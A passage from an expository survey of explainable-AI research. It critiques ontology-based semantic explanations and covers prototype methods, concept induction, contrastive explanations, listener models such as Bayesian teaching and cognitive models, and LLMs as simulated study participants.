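Lécué and Wu set one patient aside and treat the other 305 as training data. This patient was 30, had the operation in 1964, and had one positive node. They assume the classifier predicts survival. The hull contains 42 points, from which they sample 8 that are spread out by age. They then add nearby patients from the same class and repeat both steps for the other class, taking no more than 8 patients each time, so at most 32 patients represent the 305.

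### Turning values into concepts

The next step, which Lécué and Wu call semantic uplift, replaces feature values with concepts. One training patient was 35 in 1963 and had no positive nodes. These values become the concepts "The Silent Generation", "operation in the 1960s", and "no positive axillary node".

To find such concepts, the method first looks up a value's everyday category in a large knowledge graph such as DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. It then looks for the closest match to that category in an ontology of the field. Using the larger graph first makes a match more likely than searching the ontology directly. Values that still have no match are left out of the explanation, so a feature could drive a prediction without appearing there.

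The resulting list may be long, or too specific to mean much to a lay reader. The method therefore searches the ontology for more general concepts that cover several items on the list. It has three aims, which are to use few concepts, to match as many of the original ones as possible, and to give the matches a high total weight. For a candidate set *C*, the score is

score(*C*) = *a*₁ · 1/*m* + *a*₂ · 1/|*C*| + *a*₃ · Σ *γ*/dist

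Here *m* is the number of original concepts that the set covers, and |*C*| is the number of concepts in the set. For each match, the sum adds the weight *γ* of the general concept divided by the number of steps in the ontology between it and the original concept. The designer chooses *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ to set the importance of each aim.

There are too many possible sets to score them all, so the method uses random-restart hill climbing:

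1. It picks a random subset of the original concepts.
2. It moves one step through the ontology to concepts that match at least two of them. From "cat", "dog" and "ant", for instance, it could reach "mammal".
3. It keeps the best few and climbs again, until it reaches a depth limit or finds no more matches.
4. It starts again from another random subset. After a fixed number of restarts, it returns the set with the highest score.

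The method runs this search once for each class, then subtracts the other class's concept from the predicted class's concept. If the predicted class's concept is "graduate student" and the other's is "PhD student", the difference is "master's student". Formally, the difference between a concept *P* and a concept *N* consists of all the concepts that fall under *P* but not under *N*. This resembles Lipton's Difference Condition because it removes what the two classes share, but Lipton compared causes, while this step compares descriptions of past cases. If the bank's rejected customers mostly rented their homes, "tenant" could remain after the subtraction even if the program gave no weight to housing.

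Finally, the method ranks the remaining concepts. Each concept from the other class takes the rank of the remaining concept it most resembles, so the user can compare the two classes by reading across a row.

### "The Silent Generation"

For the 30-year-old patient, the concepts for the predicted class are "The Silent Generation" (with a weight of 0.9), "operation in the 1960s" (0.7) and "no positive axillary node" (0.5). The last two also describe some of the selected patients in the other class, so the subtraction removes them. This is the final explanation:

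| Rank | Predicted class: survived five years or longer | Other class: died within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Silent Generation | The G.I. Generation |
| 2 | | Operation in the 1960s; operation in the 1950s; no positive axillary node |

The model predicts that the patient will survive because the patient belongs to the Silent Generation and not to the G.I. Generation, the cohort before it.

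The classifier has no information about generations except what age and year of operation imply. Lécué and Wu define the Silent Generation as people born between 1925 and 1941. The study ended in 1970, so nobody in that group was older than 45 at surgery, and the label mostly means "young". "Aged 45 or under" would have been just as short and much clearer. The label is also inexact, because it includes a 40-year-old who had surgery in 1968 but excludes one who had surgery in 1960 and was therefore born in about 1920.

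A doctor who took the explanation at face value could learn the opposite of what the data show. Members of the Silent Generation are now in their mid-eighties or older. If younger patients in the data survive more often, then belonging to this generation suggested better survival in 1964 but suggests worse survival today. The concept is familiar, but to use the knowledge, a person needs a concept that also applies to new cases.

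Losing the lymph nodes is more serious, because the number of positive nodes is the only one of the three features that describes the disease itself. The method deletes the concept "no positive axillary node" because it applies to some selected patients in each class, regardless of how many. It would do so even if the concept applied to nine in ten of the selected survivors and only one in ten of the other selected patients. A reader therefore can't tell from the explanation what the model would predict for the same patient with ten positive nodes.

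The concept also remains in the second row of the table as evidence for the class of patients who died, so a reader could easily conclude that healthy lymph nodes are a bad sign. And the concept does not fit the patient, who had one positive node.

Lécué and Wu write that their explanations improve human understanding, but they report no test with people. The worked example is their only evidence.

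### Formulas that work against their aims

Two of the printed formulas favour the opposite of what Lécué and Wu intend, and a third does not match their description.

The first is the match count in the score for general concepts. They want to maximise the number of original concepts that a set covers, *m*, but the term is 1/*m*, which shrinks as *m* grows. A set that covers two concepts gets 1/2, and a set that covers ten gets 1/10. The sum at the end of the score partly makes up for this, because each match adds to it. Which effect is larger depends on the values of *a*₁ and *a*₃.

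The second is the importance of a concept *D* that remains after the subtraction:

imp(*D*) = (1/*n*) Σ *α* · dist(*D*, *C*)

The sum runs over the *n* concepts found for the predicted class, and *α* is each concept's weight. Importance is supposed to measure how closely *D* relates to concepts found in the data, but the formula multiplies by distance, so more distant concepts score higher. If the data contain one concept with a weight of 0.9, a concept one step away gets 0.9 and one three steps away gets 2.7. The method then discards concepts below a threshold and ranks the rest by importance, so it would drop the closest ones first. Replacing the distance with 1/(1 + distance), as in the weighting of hull points, would fix this.

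The third concerns the subtraction when each class has several concepts. Lécué and Wu want to keep only what falls under none of the other class's concepts. Their formula instead compares the concepts in pairs and keeps whatever falls outside at least one of them. "No positive axillary node" is not a kind of "G.I. Generation", so the formula would keep it, and only the importance threshold could still remove it. The worked example follows the description, not the formula, so these may be slips in the paper that never affected a program. Anyone building the method from the paper would need to correct them.

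### Showing the examples themselves

An alternative is to show people the training examples without naming what they have in common. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argued that typical examples, or prototypes, are rarely enough to convey what a complex dataset is like. People tend to over-generalise from them. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore adds "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly. For photographs of a dog breed, the prototypes were ordinary pictures, and the criticisms included dogs in costumes.

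The method relies on a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two collections of examples. It needs a similarity score for each pair of examples, such as one that runs from 1 for identical examples towards 0 for very different ones. For a dataset *X* and a set of prototypes *S*,

MMD² = (average similarity within *X*) − 2 · (average similarity between *X* and *S*) + (average similarity within *S*)

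The result is small when the prototypes are spread out in the same way as the data. The method adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the score most. Under certain conditions, this shortcut achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. To find criticisms, the method takes each example's average similarity to the data and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. It picks examples where this difference is far from zero, and an extra term keeps the criticisms varied.

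Unlike Lécué and Wu, Kim and colleagues tried their method on people. Participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to assign a new picture to one of them. Each participant worked under all four conditions:

| What participants saw for each group | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
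| The same number of random examples | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

A few well-chosen examples seem to have taught people more than the whole collection did. But this was a pilot study with four participants according to the paper, or three according to Kim and colleagues' slides. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a reading group, listed the tiny sample among the open questions. Criticisms also made people slower, and the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the conference that published the paper, objected that randomly chosen criticisms, which nobody tested, might have worked just as well.

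The experiment also measured how well people learned the groups, not how well they learned a model's behaviour. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) points out that MMD-critic is a "before the model" method, which analyses only the dataset. It would therefore choose the same loan customers whether the bank's program was good or terrible. Lécué and Wu's method at least depends on which class the model assigns to each point.

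People may also fail to see what unnamed examples are examples of. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) reports a study with 15 users of prototypes that image classifiers had learned. The users tried to guess a class from its prototypes, as in the game "Guess Who?". They did poorly with one classifier, ProtoTree, because many of its prototypes were irrelevant to the class or impossible to recognise.

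### Finding the right names

Concept induction addresses the naming problem directly. It takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and an ontology, and looks for a description that, according to the ontology, applies to every positive example and no negative one. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018) gives this definition and presents a fast approximate program called ECII. (Description logics are formal languages for writing ontologies.) Concept induction searches for the difference between classes from the start, whereas Lécué and Wu name each class separately and then subtract. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) used ECII with a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia.

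Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, tested whether such names make sense to people. They used 45 pairs of image groups, each group showing one kind of scene. Each pair had three lists of seven concepts that set the first group apart from the second. One list came from people, one from ECII, and one from GPT-4, a language model now well behind newer ones. The analysis covered 265 participants, who saw two lists at a time and chose the one that better represented what appeared only in the first group.

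Participants chose the human list over ECII's 83% of the time and over GPT-4's 69% of the time, and they chose GPT-4's over ECII's 63% of the time. So people liked the names from ECII least, even though it used a large, carefully organised ontology. The comparison favoured the human lists because their writers had seen the images, while both programs received only the names of objects in them.

The concept names people prefer may not be the most accurate. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) used concept induction, GPT-4 and the tool CLIP-Dissect to label the hidden units of an image classifier, and measured how well each label matched the units' activity. Concept induction produced notably more labels that were at least 90% accurate than either GPT-4 or CLIP-Dissect. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they addressed different questions. Together they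 suggest that choosing concepts by popularity alone could make an explanation easier to accept but less accurate about the model.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) give stronger evidence that ontologies can help people in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. They approximated neural networks with decision trees and used an ontology to guide the choice of questions in the trees. In a user study that measured response times and correct answers as well as opinions, these trees were significantly more understandable than trees built without the ontology, and they copied the networks' behaviour almost as accurately. People could follow the trees from start to finish, so the ontology did not have to supply the whole explanation, whereas for the cancer patient it does.

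### Rules that must hold

The explanation "the Silent Generation" may not hold for other patients. The method could give it even if the classifier predicted death for many members of that generation, as long as none of them were among the selected points.

In *Semantic Explanations of Classifiers through the Ontology-Based Data Management Paradigm*, Papi, Cima and colleagues (2024) rule this out by definition. An explanation must be true of the case being explained, and every other case it describes must get the same prediction. The best explanations are those for which no other valid explanation covers all the same cases and more.

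In the paper's example, a program recommends a film if its average rating from critics and the public is at least 5 out of 10 and it has no famous actors. One low-budget film with an unknown cast is rated 10 by both groups. The ontology defines a "B-movie" as a low-budget film without famous actors, and a "cult movie" as any film with a perfect rating from either group. The best explanation for the recommendation is that the film is both a cult movie and a B-movie. Any film that is both will be recommended, because it has no famous actors and one perfect rating is enough to bring the average to 5. Someone who learns this rule can correctly predict that any other film that fits it will be recommended, but can't tell what happens to films that don't. Even checking whether a proposed explanation guarantees correct predictions can take impractically long in the worst case.

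In *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues look for rules that describe a classifier's behaviour as a whole. They run the classifier on a set of examples that have descriptions in a knowledge graph. They then search for a database query that would return the examples the classifier put in a given class, and use that query as the explanation. The hierarchy of concepts makes the query shorter, because "if an image depicts a wild animal" can replace a long list of animals such as giraffes and zebras. How well the rule describes the classifier depends on the examples. If they include no wild animals outside zoos, nobody can tell from the rule whether the classifier would also label a photograph of wild animals on the savannah as a zoo.

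### Counterfactuals with meaningful changes

An ontology can also provide a sensible measure of how different two cases are, which counterfactual explanations lack. For images, the smallest change that alters a prediction may be a tweak to the pixels that no person can see. Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Choose your Data Wisely*, measure the change in concepts instead. They define the distance between two concepts as the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. Changing a cat to a dog takes 2 steps, one up to "mammal" and one down to "dog". Changing a cat to an ant takes 4, because the path runs through "animal". A designer can also set a distance by hand, for example by making the distance from an old person to a young one infinite.

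The method looks for the smallest change that leads from the original image to one the classifier puts in the desired class. It searches a collection of described images for this second image and does not edit the original. Suppose the classifier labels a picture of an animal in a forest "wild animal", and the closest picture it labels "domestic animal" shows an animal in a bedroom. The explanation is then "replace the forest with a bedroom".

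This suggests that the classifier relies on the background but does not prove it, because the two pictures may differ in ways the descriptions leave out. Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know whether the original picture with a new background would get the new label. They recommend testing the suspicion by giving the classifier pictures of wild animals in bedrooms.

Explanations used this way can teach people about a model's errors. Dervakos and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that diagnosed COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Switching a person's sex from male to female was among the most common changes that turned a negative result into a positive one. They checked the classifier's training data and found that 42% of the women had COVID-19 but only 27% of the men. An explanation that listed sound frequencies would be unlikely to have led anyone to check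 for this difference.

In their test with people, Dervakos and colleagues showed 33 evaluators a picture of a bird and two counterfactual pictures, one from their method and one from a rival that needs access to the classifier's inner workings. The evaluators judged which bird more closely resembled the original. For one classifier, they chose the new method's picture 35% of the time and the rival's 15% of the time, and for the other, 24% and 14%. In the remaining cases, they could not tell which was closer. Dervakos and colleagues conclude that their explanations are understandable and satisfactory to users, but the evaluators judged only how alike the birds looked. They did not have to say why the classifier had labelled a bird as it did, or predict its next answer.

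### Why Alice and not Bob

*Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent work to Lécué and Wu's subtraction, but it keeps the shared part of the explanation as well as the difference. It considers questions about two individuals, such as why a company interviewed Alice but not Bob. Under the company's written rules, qualified people with a journal article get an interview, anyone who leads a research group or has funding is qualified, and postdocs cannot lead groups. Alice has a journal article, leads a research group and has funding. Bob is a postdoc with a publication that is not in a journal.

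Separate answers could easily talk past each other. One might be that Alice got an interview because she has a journal article and leads a group, and the other that Bob did not because he lacks a journal article and funding. A contrastive explanation applies one pattern to both people, and it has three parts:

- **Commonality:** what is true of both. Alice and Bob have each published something.
- **Difference:** what is true only of Alice. Her publication is in a journal, and she has funding.
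- **Conflict:** any known fact about Bob that would have to change for him to match her. There is none in this case. If leading a group were the only way to qualify, the conflict would be that Bob is a postdoc.

An explanation should have as large a commonality and as small a difference and conflict as possible, but these aims can compete. In another example, Alice is a professor and a nominee, and gets a job offer. Bob is qualified but not a nominee. Under the rules, anyone who is both qualified and a nominee gets an offer, and professors count as qualified. Comparing only the recorded facts would tell Bob that he is neither a professor nor a nominee. Using the ontology as well shows that he and Alice are both qualified, so he lacked only the nomination. The commonality is useful because it tells Bob what he doesn't need to change.

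Koopmann and colleagues tested the speed of their program but not its effect on people. The program averaged 3 seconds per explanation on one collection of ontologies and 9 seconds on another, and the slowest explanation took more than eight minutes. The method explains conclusions that follow from written rules, not the predictions of a trained classifier. The bank could adapt it to its own simple formula, but for a network that learned its behaviour from data, someone would first have to find rules that describe the network accurately.

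## Choosing explanations with a model of the listener

Suppose two people at the bank ask why the program rejected our applicant, and both hear that she owes 30. A new clerk who had seen only her income learns something from this, but Maria, who knows the formula and has read the whole application, does not. An explanation method that ignores the listener will give both the same answer.

Some methods include a model of the listener, a formal description of what a person already believes and how an explanation would change those beliefs. Buçinca and colleagues used a simple model to predict which exercise a person would have chosen. Other researchers use such a model to select the explanation itself.

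### Information relative to what the listener knows

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, treat explaining as reducing the listener's surprise at a prediction. They represent a person's understanding of a case by a single number, *u*, which might be the prediction she would make herself from the few features she considers relevant. If *e* is the explanation and *ŷ* is the model's prediction, the explanation's value is the conditional mutual information

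*I*(*e*; *ŷ* | *u*) = E[ log ( *p*(*ŷ*, *e* | *u*) / ( *p*(*ŷ* | *u*) · *p*(*e* | *u*) ) ) ]

This is the average amount by which hearing *e* reduces uncertainty about the prediction *ŷ* for someone who already knows *u*. It is zero if *e* adds no information about *ŷ* beyond *u*.

Jung and Nardelli work this out for models that add up weighted features, with explanations that reveal the values of a few features. The best explanation is the set of features that, together with *u*, leaves the least variance in the prediction. In the bank's case, suppose incomes and debts are independent and each has a variance of 100. Debt counts half as much as income, so it contributes a variance of 25 to the score, and the total is 125.

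| Listener | Variance in the score before the explanation | After hearing the income | After hearing the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the applicant | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| Already knows the income | 25 | 25 | 0 |

An explainer who can reveal only one feature should therefore tell the first listener the income and the second listener the debt.

To learn *u*, the system asks each person to summarize a sample of cases. It then looks for the few features that best predict the model's output when combined with those summaries. These features are chosen for the person rather than for each case, so she hears about the same ones every time. The measure also assumes that she combines what she hears with what she knows as well as anyone could.

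A deeper problem is that the measure concerns only the prediction, not the reasons for it. Announcing "rejected" would score as high as any explanation, since it removes all uncertainty about the outcome. Jung and Nardelli can exclude such answers only by restricting which explanations the system may give. They did not test the method on people. In their demonstration, the system predicts the brightness of pixels in an aerial photograph of Helsinki for an imagined user who averages nearby pixels.

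*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses a similar measure to train the model itself. The aim is a model whose predictions a person can already guess from some signal, such as certain keywords in a post that may contain hate speech. Such a model is easy to predict, but people can learn less from it the more closely it follows their expectations.

### Bayesian teaching

Bayesian teaching treats the explainer as a teacher who chooses examples according to what a particular learner would conclude from them. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the rule as

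*P*ₜ(*x* | *Θ*) = *P*ₗ(*Θ* | *x*) · *P*(*x*) / Σ *P*ₗ(*Θ* | *x*′) · *P*(*x*′)

Here *Θ* is the target, what the listener should come to believe about the model, and *x* is one possible explanation. *P*ₗ(*Θ* | *x*) is how strongly the listener would believe the target after seeing *x*. *P*(*x*) is a prior weight, which a designer can use to favour explanations that are simple or easy to produce. The sum over all available explanations *x*′ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

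Suppose three equally available examples would lead the listener to give the truth a probability of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. These add up to 1.6, so the teacher chooses the first example with probability 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, the second with 0.5/1.6 = 0.3125, and the third with 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625.

The prior can change the order. If the third example is long and has a prior of 0.2, while the other two have priors of 0.4 each, the products are 0.08, 0.20 and 0.18. The second example is then the most likely choice, with a probability of about 0.43. A designer who always wants the best explanation can pick the one with the largest product instead of choosing at random.

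The listener's existing beliefs enter through *P*ₗ. Suppose an example is twice as likely to occur if the target is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a listener who starts undecided, at 0.5, ends up 0.67 sure of the target. One who starts at 0.1 reaches only 0.18, so she needs a stronger example to become as confident.

Yang and colleagues argue that every explanation method has a model of the listener, even if its designers never state one. LIME's implicit listener is someone who can turn a list of weights into a decision boundary near the case. RISE, which finds the important parts of an image by covering up random areas, uses the classifier itself as the listener. Few loan applicants resemble either of these listeners. The equation does not show whether the model of the listener is accurate, and Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate one will produce unreliable and confusing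 explanations.

### Belief projection

People who know nothing about a classifier tend to assume it will classify things as they would. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) calls this belief projection and tests whether well-chosen explanations can correct it.

They asked 631 online participants to guess how a "robot", the widely used image classifier ResNet-50, would label photographs. Each trial showed a photograph and two possible labels. In one trial, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a barn as a flagpole. Each participant did 150 trials without feedback, and the classifier was right on 50 and wrong on 100. A participant who recognised every image and assumed the classifier did too would predict all of its right answers and none of its mistakes, scoring 33% overall.

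The experiment's 15 conditions varied in whether the labels were informative, whether participants saw two example images from each category, and whether they saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier. In some conditions, Bayesian teaching selected helpful examples, meaning sets of four images that led a simulated listener to the classifier's answer with a probability above 0.8. In others, the helpfulness of the examples varied at random. The simulated listener was a modified ResNet-50, so it was nearly a copy of the classifier.

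The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's answer, for the 76 people who saw no explanation and the 66 who saw both helpful examples and maps.

| | No explanation | Helpful examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people behaved much as belief projection implies. The effect was strongest for familiar categories, where people were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its mistakes. Explanations made people more likely to expect mistakes, but they still predicted fewer of them than they would have by tossing a coin.

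The overall improvement depends on the test's unusually high share of classifier mistakes. If people predicted the classifier's correct answers and mistakes as accurately as they did in the test, but the classifier was right 90% of the time, explanations would lower their overall score from about 80% to 75%. With the same prediction accuracy, explanations would raise the score only if the classifier was right less than about 64% of the time.

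The maps helped people predict the classifier's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Examples in general made no significant difference. Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong.

The simulated listener's estimates of how helpful the examples would be tracked participants' success on trials the classifier got right. On trials the classifier got wrong, where people most needed help, the estimates had no detectable relation to participants' success (*p* = 0.89). Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their simulated listener is well calibrated to people.

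The explanations also stayed on the screen while people answered, and they contained hints. The map on each test photograph showed what supported the label the classifier had chosen, and the helpful examples pointed towards that label. The experiment shows that such hints can weaken belief projection while people are looking at them, but it did not test what participants knew about the classifier afterwards.

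Bayesian teaching in this form also gives everyone the same examples. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a model to each person. The person labels some images, and the system then estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well they use each of the concepts the classifier relies on. Someone who notices colours but not shapes would put red cylinders and red cubes in the same class, and should see examples that teach them about shape.

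I-CEE chooses example images whose explanations most reduce the simulated person's confidence in the classifier's label. The idea comes from research on the hypercorrection effect, the finding that people learn more from correcting errors they were confident about. In a study with 100 people, those who saw I-CEE's examples predicted the classifier's decisions better than those who saw examples from Bayesian teaching.

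### How people read rules and weights

A Bayesian listener makes full use of whatever she sees, but real people forget numbers, take shortcuts and sometimes ignore the explanation. Cognitive models simulate these habits, so a designer can estimate how people will interpret an explanation before showing it to them.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built such a model, CoXAM, for two common kinds of explanation. "Weights" give a number to multiply each feature by, as in the bank's formula. "Rules" form a small decision tree.

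They first asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output. Students given rules followed the decision tree from branch to branch. Those given weights either did rough arithmetic or remembered only which way each feature pushed the answer. In a second task, students had to alter one feature to change the AI's output, and some repeated a change they had made before.

In the main study, 340 online participants did both tasks with an AI that classified wines or mushrooms by six features. The study excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how to read the explanations, so its results describe only people who could already read them. On some trials the explanation was on the screen, and on others people had to rely on memory.

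People remembered weights better than rules. When the rules were hidden, people's accuracy in predicting the AI's output fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wines. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Working from memory on wines, people who had learned weights were more accurate than those who had learned rules (72.3% against 63.9%). But for mushrooms, with the explanation in view, people were more accurate with rules than with weights (78.7% against 65.6%). People found it harder to change the AI's output than to predict it. For wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules.

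The better format therefore depended on the data and on whether people had to remember it. It is less clear how much either format taught them, because participants learned the AI's answer after every prediction and no group received this feedback without explanations.

CoXAM simulates a person with a limited memory. A weight or a rule becomes easier to recall the more often and the more recently the simulated person has used it. CoXAM then chooses among the students' strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

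value of a strategy = probability of a right answer − *γ* × expected time

Here *γ* is the penalty for each second a strategy takes. For people who had seen both formats for wines, CoXAM estimated that following the tree took 9.1 seconds and judging by remembered weights took 11.1 seconds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first strategy is right 72% of the time, the second 73% of the time, and *γ* is 0.01. The values are then 0.629 and 0.619, so the simulated person follows the tree even though it is slightly less accurate. CoXAM's actual simulations also favored the tree in this condition.

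Across 12 combinations of dataset, format and visibility, CoXAM's average accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for predicting the AI's output and at 0.72 for changing it. Rawshan and colleagues had already tuned CoXAM to each participant's answers, so these correlations show that it can reproduce observed behaviour but are weaker evidence that it could forecast how people will respond to a new explanation.

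### How people read feature scores

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) did similar work on feature attribution. Some participants saw signed scores, like "income −10, debt −5". Others saw importance scores, which showed how strongly a feature had supported the AI's answer without revealing that answer. After interviews with 20 students, the main study tested 335 people on three datasets with five features each.

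The sign made a large difference to how people reasoned. People shown signed scores added them up for each answer. People shown importance scores used several strategies, and one of these was a mistake: they looked only at the pattern of scores and ignored the features' values. In 22% to 35% of sessions with importance scores, depending on the dataset, people seem to have ignored the explanation. These figures are inferred from the strategy that best fitted each person's answers. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants.

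People can work out the AI's answer by adding up the signed scores, so testing them with the scores hidden was more informative. People who had trained with either kind of score generally still predicted the AI better than people who had never seen any, although the significance of the differences varied between datasets. This is knowledge transfer, at least over a few minutes. Once the signed scores were hidden, between 32% and 65% of sessions still fitted the adding-up strategy, and in the rest people went back to judging by a few features they thought important.

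The CoAX model matched individual answers more closely than three ordinary machine-learning models. It also has more adjustable settings, which make a close match easier. On a measure that penalises extra settings, a small neural network did better than CoAX for signed scores (21.3 against 25.7; lower is better), although Rawshan and colleagues mark CoAX as the best fit. They recommend CoAX only for forming hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still need real users.

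### Explanations made from the listener's own reasons

Yang, Vong and colleagues modelled people's beliefs in order to change them. The MIND-X method uses people's beliefs as material for the explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to fake product reviews.

Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake review. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses, and distrusted long descriptions, contradictions and repeated urging to buy. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained its verdict by naming a cue, describing how people perceive it, and saying why it mattered. In one case, ChatGPT called a review fake partly because the writer had bought the same product for a daughter's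 Christmas present and a son's birthday.

For comparison, 166 online shoppers also saw highlighted words from a different fake-review classifier. They compared the two explanations for each of six reviews, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (ChatGPT's text much better). On average, they preferred the text on every measure, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust.

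Ratings of satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, so people were probably reporting one general impression rather than separate advantages. The instructions asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", but ChatGPT classified all six reviews correctly, so the study could not show whether such an explanation would also convince people of a wrong verdict. Naveed and colleagues did not test whether anyone became better at spotting fake reviews or at predicting the classifier's verdicts.

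MIND-X also risks teaching people what they already believe. One interviewee had thought that fake reviews were long and polished, and learned from the classifications in the study that this isn't always so. An explanation built on her original belief would have sounded right to her without correcting it. Designers can still use the interviews to find out which words and concepts people understand, but they also need to know which of the interviewees' beliefs are wrong, and the method has no step for checking that.

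### Simulated listeners

Language models might make good simulated listeners because they have learned from so much human writing, but they would have to know what people find difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* with more than 20 models and over 4,000 questions from medical, English-language and college-admission exams. They gave the models each question with its correct answer, asked for an estimate of its difficulty, and compared the estimates with how hard the questions had been for real test-takers.

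The average rank correlation was only 0.28, where 1 would mean that a model had ordered the questions perfectly. It ranged from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but within this group the more capable models did not reliably estimate better. The models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were, much like the experts who, according to Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

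Telling a model to act as a weak student had inconsistent effects, because the model could not reliably suppress its own knowledge. Averaging a model's estimates over several such roles raised the overall correlation somewhat, to 0.35. The models also agreed with one another more than with people, so a designer who consulted several of them could mistake their agreement for evidence of accuracy.

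In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested only whether a simulated listener would rank different kinds of explanation in the same order as people had. They adapted five earlier studies with human participants and gave them to 14 multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. The rank correlation between the models and people averaged 0.65.

| Task | What the study compared | Average correlation |
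|---|---|---|
| Rating film recommendations | 6 kinds of explanation | 0.76 |
| Learning to classify new cases | 3 kinds of explanation | 0.71 |
| Classifying people's incomes | No AI advice and 2 kinds of explained advice | 0.67 |
| Improving a classifier's training data | 3 kinds of explanation | 0.57 |
| Rating plans for rejected loan applicants | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The standard in the last row is lower than in the others. The row shows that the models' responses, like people's, expressed less willingness to follow plans that required bigger changes.

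Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can get the order right even if its scores are wrong, using the analogy of two badly adjusted thermometers. Let *μ* be people's average score with an explanation and *ε* the model's error in estimating it. The model is sure to order explanations *i* and *j* correctly if

|*ε*ᵢ − *ε*ⱼ| < |*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ|

In the study of learning, people scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. A model that overestimated both scores by 20 points would still rank them correctly. If it overestimated the first by 18 points and the second by 21, it would predict 81.6% and 82.4% and rank them incorrectly. Simulated listeners are therefore most reliable when explanations differ greatly in their effects, which is also when a small study with people would be enough to tell them apart.

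The correlations are less precise than they look, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and half of all possible orders of three items correlate positively with the correct one. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the later GPT-5.5 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.8. On the task of improving training data, Claude Opus 4.8 had a correlation of −0.5 with the human order. In an additional task with written biographies, the models did so well without advice that explanations could do little to help, so the models were poor substitutes for people who did need help.

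Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants alongside studies with people, for example to choose which designs to pilot. That use fits the evidence, including the results from Li and colleagues, because it requires only a rough ranking of a few different designs by their average effect. Choosing an explanation for one rejected applicant is harder because the bank has to know what she in particular believes about the decision, and it may have to ask her.

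## Explanation as conversation

If the bank asks the applicant what she believes, its explanation becomes a conversation. Denis Hilton, who helped develop the abnormal conditions model, holds that explaining is always conversation. Miller reports that Hilton distinguishes diagnosing a cause, which a person can do alone, from presenting it to resolve a listener's puzzlement. The presentation can fail even if the diagnosis is correct, because the cause may be irrelevant to the listener's question.

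Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that researchers should study each answer together with its question, because the same question can imply different foils, or contrasting cases. "Why did the United States drop an atomic bomb on Japan?" needs one answer if the foil is winning by conventional means, and another if the foil is dropping one on North Korea in 1951.

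Hilton also distinguishes why something happened from what someone is like. Suppose Paul helps Linda. Almost everyone who knows Linda helps her, and Paul helps almost everyone else, but he has hardly ever helped her before. In experiments, people mostly attributed such an event to something about the occasion. Hilton thinks they would still conclude that Paul is helpful. Similarly, an applicant who asks about her rejection may want to know about her own case or about how the program treats people in general, and a good answer to one question can mislead her about the other.

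### Grice's maxims

Hilton took his rules for good explanations from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice observed that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires. He sorted the specific requirements into four groups of maxims. Suppose our applicant, who earns 40 and owes 30, asks a loan officer what would have got her the loan. The officer could break each maxim and repair the breach as follows:

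| Maxim | What it requires | Breach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
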